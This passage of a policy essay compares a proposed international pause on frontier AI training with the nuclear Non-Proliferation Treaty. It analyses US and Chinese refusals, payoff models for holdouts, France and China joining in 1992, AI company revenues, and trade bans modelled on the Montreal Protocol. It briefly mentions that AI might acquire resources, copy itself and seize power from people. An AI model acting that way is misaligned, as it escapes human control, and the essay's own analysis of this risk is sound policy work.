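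Gao's exception is broader than it sounds, because a system that changes its own objectives is close to what advocates of a pause fear most. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to stop before such systems exist or after somebody has identified one. Xue's warning is a good argument for stopping before they exist.

Chinese policy also goes well beyond refusal. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, and even the first version included the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize power from people. It is guidance rather than law, and it sets no ceiling on training. China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) similarly treats the question as how to develop and govern AI effectively.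 *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"), a state news agency dispatch from Hong Kong by 谢 (2026), reports calls for clear laws and cooperation but leaves out the quarrel over slowing down. Washington and Beijing were also planning talks on frontier AI risks in September, according to Reuters' sources.

American leaders also refused, for reasons that closely fit the security model. President Trump said on 14 September that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Judging by these statements, either the United States or China could be the holdout.

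All three of Sagan's motives are easy to find in 2026. Each government fears the other's lead, and people who run laboratories or sell chips have their own reasons to oppose limits. Status is probably a stronger motive for refusing limits on AI than it was for refusing limits on nuclear weapons by the 1990s. By then, Sagan argues, belonging to the NPT had become more respectable than testing a bomb, which helped persuade Ukraine to give up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. No similar change has happened with AI, and countries still gain prestige by building a leading model, as they did by testing a bomb in 1960.

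India's files are a reason not to rely too heavily on public statements, Chinese or American. A better test of China's fairness objection would be to offer it equal limits with looser chip controls. If China refused that too, the objection would look like a pretext.

### The leaders would have to stop too

The NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their arsenals, and Haksar thought the treaty reflected a "coincidence of interest" between them. Sagan, who supports the treaty, agrees that its norms could not have taken hold unless the most powerful states had thought those norms served their narrow interests. Critics therefore see the NPT as a cartel of established producers that keeps newcomers out.

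A frontier pause would fall hardest on the leaders. American laboratories do most of the largest training runs and would have to stop them, and the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. Countries that trail the United States would object that a pause could keep them behind.

The cartel interpretation still holds in a weaker form. Li Yong, a trade researcher whom Qi interviewed, called the slowdown campaign a story that capital tells to protect its own interests. Some American critics also warn that government intervention would mainly protect established firms. They have a point about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which would shield the owners of existing large models from new competitors, even though the institute has no models of its own to protect.

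The reply is that uncontrolled superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would harm the country that builds it as well as its rivals, which is how *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats it. If this is right, the United States would gain from halting its own development as well as from a Chinese halt, and China can reason the same way. A cartel would want only its competitors to stop, so a proposal can be judged by how much it restrains the country making it. The draft does well on this test because its cap would halt American training first. Amodei's September plan does less well because it would slow American companies partly on the understanding that authoritarian states stay behind.

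### When refusing pays

Whether a shared danger is enough to keep a state inside depends on how large the state thinks it is. Suppose that every other state pauses and one considers carrying on. If it succeeds, it wins a prize worth V. With probability r, the project ends in a catastrophe that destroys the state along with everyone else, a loss of L. Pausing counts as zero. Carrying on is then worth

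(1 − r)V − rL,

which is positive only if r is below V/(V + L). With V = 10 and L = 90, the limit is 10%. At a risk of 5% the state gains 5 by continuing, and at 20% it loses 10. A government that thought the loss a hundred times as large as the prize would stop at about 1%.

For a first atomic bomb, r was close to zero. Los Alamos physicists considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. A bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, so after that the danger to a country building its first one came from an enemy's attack or retaliation, and it could hope to deter both. The condition was therefore easy to meet. Very few of the states that refrained thought that building a bomb would destroy them. They refrained mostly because a bomb was expensive or of little use to them.

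The calculation changes if a rival is already racing, because a state that stays out still faces the rival's catastrophe. Suppose that a race by one country carries a 20% risk and a race by both 25%, since each hurries the other. Suppose too that losing to the rival costs 10, and that two racers have even chances of winning. The payoffs to the state are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
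| State pauses | 0 | −26 |
| State races | −10 | −22.5 |

The state does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, even though the risk is then far above 10%. Once the rival is racing, only the risk that the state's own entry adds counts against joining, and with these numbers racing is the better choice until the joint risk reaches about 29%. If the two projects could fail independently, each with a 20% chance, the joint risk would be 36%, so the state would do better to stay out even while its rival raced.

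People who oppose a pause often argue that it is a dominated strategy, meaning that a state does worse by pausing whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That warning applies only to the right-hand column, where the rival races. Pausing is dominated if racing is also better in the left-hand column, where the rival pauses, and in this example that requires a risk below 10%. If the risk is 5% with one racer and 6.25% with two, racing yields 5 and pausing yields 0 when the rival pauses, while racing yields about −5.6 and pausing yields −14 when the rival races.

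The two sides may also disagree about r. If Washington put it at 20% and Beijing, like Xu, saw much less to worry about, Beijing would race whatever Washington did. Washington would then race too, despite its fears.

### What the published models add

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a more detailed model. Two states each choose to pause, with no risk, or to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win. They base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing raises a state's chance of winning. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if the cost of catastrophe, C, measured in multiples of the prize, satisfies

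C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1; σ measures uncertainty about the technology; and P is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1, P = 0.5), the threshold is about 1.6. A second formula puts the threshold for pausing even against a racing rival at about 8.9. Between the two thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is less sure that it would win by racing.

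In this model, the follower is more likely than the leader to hold out. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it would pause alongside a pausing follower no matter how much harm a catastrophe would cause. The follower would pause alongside a pausing leader only if that harm were at least 3.6 times the value of the prize, because rushing gives it the best chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

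The paper's thresholds are probably too optimistic about a long halt. In its model, a state that pauses can still win the race safely, so it gives up only some of its chance of winning. Under an agreement lasting decades, it would give up nearly all of that chance. The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023. These do show growing concern, but the American replies in September suggest that fear of losing to China still outweighs it.

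A race also unfolds over years, and each side can watch the other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm can gain by changing course on its own. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, and even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

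Two equal firms that start level with safety do better by pacing than by racing if the effective yearly risk exceeds the profit growth they give up. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 4% a year and pacing by 2%, the break-even risk is 2% a year. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China.

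In their pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races until it catches up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safety line and waits. China's refusal to slow down now is therefore consistent with being willing to pace later, once it has caught up. But the United States would have to let China catch up, and Johnson's objection to a moratorium was that this might happen.

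## How France and China joined the NPT in 1992

A state that refuses an agreement may later join it. France and China stayed out of the NPT in 1968 and joined in 1992, and they are the only armed holdouts to join without giving up their weapons. By then France had followed most of the treaty's rules for years, while China had helped another country towards a bomb.

### France kept most of the rules

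Charles de Gaulle's government did not consider the NPT disarmament, because it did not limit the superpowers' arsenals, and France had boycotted the Geneva talks that produced the treaty. When France abstained in the UN vote on the treaty in June 1968, its delegate said that France would not sign but would behave exactly like the countries that did.

This promise required little of France. The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state covered France whether it joined or not, so France could behave like a member while continuing to build and test its own bombs. It had to avoid helping other countries get nuclear weapons, and it could sell them nuclear equipment only if the IAEA could inspect it.

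In the late 1950s France had agreed to help Israel build the Dimona reactor and a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. It made no deal as bad as that after 1968, but its sales in the mid-1970s were still risky:

- **Pakistan** ordered a reprocessing plant in 1974. France pulled out in 1978, after its engineers had handed over most of the plans.
- **South Korea** ordered a smaller reprocessing plant in 1975 and cancelled it the next year under American pressure.
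- **Iraq** bought a research reactor that ran on weapons-grade uranium. Israel bombed it in 1981.
- **South Africa** ordered two power reactors in 1976.

All four deals included IAEA inspections, so France technically kept its promise. But once the owner of a reprocessing plant expels the inspectors, it can use the plutonium in a bomb. NPT members took the same risk. In June 1975, less than two months after ratifying the treaty, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing technology. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier.

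India's 1974 nuclear test led exporters to draw up a list of items they would sell only under safeguards, and led the main suppliers to begin meeting in London to agree on common guidelines. France took part in the talks, and in December 1976 it announced that it would export no more reprocessing plants. The talks probably did more to change French policy than NPT membership would have, because they included France's competitors. A French firm that turned down a sale therefore had less reason to fear that a German firm would take it.

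Some gaps remained in France's nuclear export controls. In February 1990 President Mitterrand offered Pakistan a power reactor, although Pakistan kept other nuclear plants closed to inspectors. The sale never went through. In September 1991, three months after announcing that it would join the NPT, France began requiring buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites.

France faced almost no penalty for staying outside the NPT. Declassified American documents show that the United States secretly helped it with missiles and warheads from the early 1970s. The treaty did not forbid this, because it bans such help only to countries it does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states.

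### China joined first and complied later

The People's Republic of China had no part in writing the NPT. The government on Taiwan still held China's seat at the United Nations in 1968 and signed the treaty in China's name. Beijing denounced the treaty as a superpower plot to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

China's exports did far more harm than France's. A declassified State Department briefing paper from June 1983 concluded that China had helped Pakistan produce material for a bomb and possibly design one. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, later wrote that China had also supplied a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. In 1983 China agreed to build a reactor in Algeria, another country outside the NPT, and the project became public only in 1991.

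China changed its declared policy during those years. It joined the IAEA in January 1984 and soon took one of the board seats reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Also that January, Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. China wanted foreign reactors, and the United States would not sell it any without such assurances. *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros's history of Chinese policy on the spread of weapons, gives American diplomacy much of the credit for that policy's gradual change.

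China's exports remained a problem after it joined the NPT in March 1992. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium centrifuges. Because China was a member, the sale made it look as if it was breaking the treaty. The United States imposed no sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear plants that were closed to inspectors. It did not join the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004.

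France was already following the NPT's rules when it joined in 1992, but China was not yet fully following them. Following the rules from outside can lead to membership, but a country may also join without changing its behaviour.

### Why both joined when they did

Both countries joined the treaty as nuclear-weapon states and gave up no weapons. France had roughly 500 warheads at the time and China perhaps 200 to 250. Ten weeks after joining, China carried out the largest underground test in its history. These easy terms made it possible for both to join, but they had been available since 1968, so they don't explain why the two joined in 1992.

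Historians have suggested several triggers, and the order of events helps to test them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June 1991 | France announces that it will join |
| Late June and July 1991 | Inspectors uncover Iraq's secret enrichment programme |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins |
| 10 August 1991 | China announces that it will join |
| 9 March 1992 | China joins |
| 3 August 1992 | France joins |

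The discoveries in Iraq and South Africa's entry into the NPT both came after France announced its decision, so they can't explain it, though they could have influenced China. The Gulf War earlier that year may have influenced France, which had sold Iraq a reactor.

For China, the French announcement probably mattered more than either, since it left China about to become the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. Isolation was already a problem for Beijing, because Western governments had imposed sanctions and stopped most high-level visits after it crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Premier Li Peng told Toshiki Kaifu of Japan, the first G7 leader to visit since the crackdown, of China's decision to join the NPT. Choosing Kaifu as the audience is good evidence that China wanted to repair its reputation, though Chinese officials were also under American pressure over their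 exports.

The conference due in 1995 gave both countries a reason to join soon. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and at the conference its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. France and China had sent observers to the 1990 review conference, but only members could vote in 1995. Joining also gave each of them a veto over amendments.

The best explanation is that joining required little of France and China while the benefits of membership were growing. France gave up almost nothing, as it had already accepted most of the export rules. China took on more new obligations but had a greater need for the diplomatic gain. Neither had won any change to the treaty. China joined on the terms it had called discriminatory for two decades, which favoured it as a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

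### What comparable terms would mean for China

The NPT confirmed a position that China already held, whereas an AI pause in late 2026 would confirm that China was second, some months behind the United States. To make membership as attractive as it was in 1992, an agreement would have to offer China a position it wanted to keep, as the NPT did automatically.

One possibility is a share in writing the rules. France and China joined a treaty that others had written, but its terms put them in the privileged class. A pause with a single cap would have no privileged class, so China would have more reason to insist on helping to set the cap and decide how inspections work. Its foreign ministry has already hinted at this. Asked in September whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for governing AI, the ministry's spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel and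 called for a "fair and equitable" system, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Applying the same training cap to both countries would answer the complaint that a slowdown is meant to hold China back, but it would not make them equal. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so if both capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP, American companies could still run about seven times as many copies of a given model. China might therefore ask for access to more chips, or for a limit on total computing power as well as on single training runs. The United States would find either demand hard to accept while it treats its lead as a safeguard.

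China could also ask for a permanent seat, with a veto, on the body that governs the pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft partly provides for this by making the United States and China the first members of its executive council. China's experience at the IAEA suggests that this might help. It took a board seat there, and with it a share in running the NPT's inspection system, eight years before it joined the treaty. An AI agency that China could join without accepting a cap might work the same way.

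A country outside a pause agreement could also follow its rules informally, as France did with the NPT, but it would have to give up much more. France gave up some export sales and kept its weapons programme. A Chinese government that behaved like a member would have to stop its companies from training larger models, which is all the agreement requires of members. Other countries would also find this harder to check, because a training run doesn't involve a foreign buyer as a French reactor sale did.

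The closest match to French restraint would be a limit on what Chinese developers release. Many of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Beijing could require safety tests before publication, or forbid publishing models above some level of ability, without signing anything. Outsiders could easily check compliance by looking at what the companies released, but the limit would not cover a dangerous model that a company kept to itself.

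### The first steps in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, though not about limits on training. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little followed. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

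Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced two commitments, which both Xinhua and the White House announced. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

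The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference is trivial, but a pause would need a shared definition of what it restricted.

Chinese commentators saw this problem. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?") after speaking to people close to the talks on both sides. It wanted the two countries to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one. It also asked for full Chinese participation and for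 more countries to be heard.

This agenda resembles what nuclear exporters did after 1974, when they agreed on a list of sensitive items before most of them accepted tighter limits on sales. Both governments could later use a common scale of AI risks to decide where a pause should begin, and incident reports would give them evidence about the danger. That evidence could matter a lot if Chinese leaders doubt the danger because their own laboratories have not seen it.

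American plans for November were similar. In a speech on the 10th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and set up a direct way to warn of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they would keep competing.

The clearest results that month came from the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China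 Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes neither the military rule nor the guardrails. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. A promise that only one side has described in detail is a weak basis for a treaty, although Xi's wording is compatible with what Bessent said.

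Even the American version would leave both countries free to train any model they liked. Trump said on the day of the meeting that he opposed strong regulation of AI, and three days earlier his government had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. In 1992 the United States had no comparable policy of pushing China out of the position the NPT recognised.

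In the 2026 Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step. But an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so Abiri wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This modest extension would come close to the informal limit on releases that China could adopt by itself.

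Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the September summit expected small steps like these and doubted that substantial cooperation would come soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as important to global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) also found no major breakthrough, though analysts there valued the new working groups for keeping disputes from escalating. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

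### A cheap concession and a long wait

France and China show that a holdout may join once membership requires it to give up little and brings it some standing. Their cases are poor evidence that a holdout would join an agreement that took away the technology itself. South Africa did give up its bombs to join the NPT, but the threats that had led it to build them had faded by then.

Delay is also a problem, because an AI agreement might have far less time to grow stronger than the nuclear rules did. Robichaud is encouraged that weak nuclear rules grew stronger over about three decades, helped by shocks such as India's test and the discoveries in Iraq. France took eight years to move from its 1968 promise to its ban on exporting reprocessing plants. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would fit well under the cap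 in their draft in eight years.

The NPT's members could tolerate waiting 24 years for China to join because its arsenal stayed fairly small and they could deter its use. The delay still did harm, since China gave Pakistan its most damaging help before joining the treaty, and Pakistan kept its weapons programme after China joined.

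## What a holdout earns: weapons without a market and AI with one

France and China earned very little by staying outside the NPT for two decades. Looser export rules may have helped them sell some reactors and equipment, but their warheads brought in nothing. No state sells nuclear weapons openly, and a government that owns them must keep paying for guards, maintenance and missiles. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study led by Stephen Schwartz, put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion. A state that joined the NPT without a bomb was therefore avoiding an expense, whereas a developer that joined an AI pause would be giving up future income, perhaps to whoever stayed outside.

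### Reactors in exchange for bombs

The NPT could offer its members something in return for forgoing weapons because nuclear technology also has civilian uses. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90%. A country can have nuclear electricity without coming close to a bomb if another country makes its fuel. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and four South Korean-built reactors now produce about a quarter of its electricity.

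*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that this separation made it much easier to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It goes too far in calling reprocessing unique to bomb-making, since France reprocesses used fuel to recycle the plutonium in power reactors. Enrichment separates civilian from military use even less clearly. Enriching uranium to 4.5% for reactor fuel takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, and the same centrifuges can do the rest. This is why other governments have argued with Iran for two decades over a programme it calls civilian.

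The separation of civilian from military uses failed completely for "peaceful nuclear explosions". A device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and no inspector could have distinguished a peaceful device from a weapon. In the 1960s both superpowers hoped to use nuclear blasts to dig canals and release natural gas. One American test in 1962 left a crater almost 400 metres wide. Article V of the NPT promised non-nuclear members a share of the benefits, with the nuclear powers supplying the explosions. India described its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion, and Brazil and Argentina claimed a right to such explosions.

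Peaceful nuclear explosions are the closest nuclear parallel to frontier AI, because the product was also the dangerous object. They caused less trouble than they might have because they weren't profitable. The American programme released natural gas, but it was radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. The United States ended its programme in 1977, and the Soviet Union carried out its last such explosion in 1988.

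### What AI earns in late 2026

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing give some of the best figures. Its revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. By 31 October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's rate at over $40 billion in August. They calculate that the two companies' combined rate had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year.

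Anthropic is still losing money. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment to financing agreements. The operating loss, which is a better guide to the business itself, was about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over the same period.

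Investment is far larger than revenue. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion this year on data centres, chips and other equipment, and compares this with the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence. Not all of it is for AI, since SpaceX also builds rockets and about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending was outside its cloud division. The four companies other than SpaceX spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) expects those four to spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless somebody slows the industry down.

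How much of American economic growth comes from AI depends on what one counts. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, by the first official estimate, and that investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4%. The government has since raised the growth figure to 4.3%. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth to AI-related investment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

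Slok's estimate covers only investment, and many of the chips and computers are imported. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The comparison leaves out data-centre construction, but it suggests that the direct net effect on growth was small. Much of the income went to chipmakers in places such as Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would also lose from a pause.

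The indirect effects may matter more to politicians. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes strong consumer spending to a rise in share prices driven by AI. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because investors worried about the cost of AI. A government that announced a pause would have to expect a fall at least as large.

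### How the money creates holdouts

Negotiators can't offer a state safe frontier AI in exchange for giving up the dangerous kind, because the same model is both. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists find new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A developer can block some such requests. The risk of losing control is much harder to remove, because it comes from a model's ability to plan and act without supervision, which customers pay for when they buy an AI agent.

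A pause could still leave older models available, along with specialised ones for jobs such as predicting the shapes of proteins. These would be useful, but they would not satisfy a customer who wanted the best general model. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable with each improvement. A nuclear state can therefore stop improving its weapons and keep most of the benefit, whereas an AI company that stops improving its models risks losing customers to a competitor with a better one.

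Companies also have spending commitments that they need growth to meet. Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Its revenue is now $81 billion a year. If a pause held revenue at that level, Anthropic could not meet those commitments from sales. A company in that position has a strong reason to lobby its government against joining a pause, or to insist that its rivals join too.

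Amodei takes the second position. His September essay says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus the same way. On his reading, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and says it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its research. In his November essay, Amodei replies that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice but a small one compared with a pause of several years.

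Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies with such incentives should be trusted to regulate themselves. He notes that when Anthropic called for pacing, it was winning the race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. The nuclear weapons laboratories also lobbied, but governments funded them, so a government that wanted to join the NPT could cut their budgets. AI developers get their money from customers and investors instead.

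The gain from staying outside a pause also grows as others join. Suppose ten countries each have one developer and a tenth of the world's customers. Together, customers would pay an extra $50 billion a year for models better than those available when the pause begins. If nobody pauses, each developer gets $5 billion of this. If five pause, the other five get $10 billion each, and a single holdout would get all $50 billion. The last country to join would therefore give up ten times as much as the first.

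Customers seem to switch quickly. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% between the second and third quarters, from a much higher rate earlier in the year. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic models that users disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI. One quarter is weak evidence, and he notes that the season may have contributed. But if a modest difference in quality can move customers within months, a holdout that kept improving for two years while everyone else paused could take a large share of the market.

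Researchers might follow the customers to a holdout, since many researchers want to work on the most advanced models, but this is less certain. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of its safety practices, and these recruits would be unlikely to leave for a holdout. Moving from California to Beijing or Abu Dhabi is also a bigger step than changing employers in San Francisco.

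### Lessons from carbon and the ozone layer

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, which they call leakage. When some countries tax carbon, part of their heavy industry moves to countries that don't, and their lower demand for fuel makes it cheaper elsewhere. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found average leakage of about 14%, meaning that emissions elsewhere rose by about 14 tonnes for every 100 tonnes the participating countries cut. A charge on the carbon in imports lowered the average to about 6%.

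These numbers are encouraging for climate policy, because most of the emissions cut survives, but less so for AI. A cement works that moves abroad does about the same damage per tonne as before. But money that moves to an AI holdout pays for its next training run, so leakage would speed up the development the pause was meant to stop.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with leakage by banning trade. From 1990 its members could not import chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from non-members, and later rules also banned CFC exports to non-members and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The NPT, by contrast, lets members sell nuclear equipment to non-members under safeguards. The Montreal ban made staying outside more costly with each country that joined. A non-member could keep trading if it showed that it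 was obeying the rules, whereas France got less for behaving like an NPT member. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the Protocol.

Other factors besides the trade ban helped. Rich countries agreed in 1990 to help poorer ones pay for the change, and China and India joined within the next two years. Producers also had substitutes to sell. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to earn money from their replacements. AI developers have no substitute that does everything a more capable model would do without the added risk.

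A similar ban on AI would remove the extra reward for being the last holdout. In the ten-country example, suppose members of the pause refuse to buy from developers outside it. Five outsiders would then share half of the world's customers, and a single outsider would have only those in its own country. Either way, each outsider would earn $5 billion, the same as if nobody had paused. Because a holdout would still keep its home market, the ban would need to be combined with other penalties or rewards.

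### What a pause would leave to earn

The figures for AI revenue overstate what members would give up in a pause, which is the income from future improvement. Anthropic's $81 billion a year comes from models that already exist, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would let people keep using them. Sales could keep rising as more businesses adopted AI, and developers would save the cost of training. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the largest model may not be the best sales pitch.

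But investors are paying for that future income. Anthropic's $30 trillion estimate is about 370 times its present revenue, and even if one discounts it heavily as advertising, most of the company's expected value depends on future income. Existing models would also hold their price only while nobody sold a better one. The argument is therefore strong for a pause that every major developer joins, or one with a secret cheater that sells nothing. It is much weaker when an open holdout can offer its new model to the members' customers.

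Secrecy would also limit what a cheater could earn. A company that trained a forbidden model could not advertise it or sell it to thousands of businesses without revealing the secret. It could still earn something by using the model privately to write software or do research, but the main temptation would be strategic. A holdout doesn't need secrecy because its model is legal at home, so it can publish test results, sign contracts and raise money from investors.

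Members would therefore have to close their own markets to a holdout, and its losses would depend on the size of its home market. The UAE wants to export AI services and has few customers at home, so it would lose most of the potential earnings. China or the United States would keep hundreds of millions of domestic customers. Their companies could also use the new models to design drugs, machines and software to sell abroad. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. Customs officers would find it similarly hard to enforce a ban on drugs that a forbidden model had helped to design.

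## Private developers and the A.Q. Khan network

Private people and companies can undermine treaties between governments. The worst nuclear case was the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who built Pakistan's enrichment programme from stolen designs and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. An AI company that refused to pause would be more dangerous than Khan in one respect, because it could build the forbidden system itself. But its own government could stop it much more easily.

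### How the network grew

In May 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco. Urenco is a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In late 1974 the firm gave him secret German centrifuge designs to translate, and he copied them. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with the designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers. In 1983 a court in Amsterdam sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for attempted espionage, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

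Pakistan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta under Khan's direction, with parts his agents bought in Europe. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 after it could not persuade Pakistan to open the plant to inspectors, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Khan later claimed that Kahuta was making weapons-grade uranium by 1982. By then the United States had promised new aid because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

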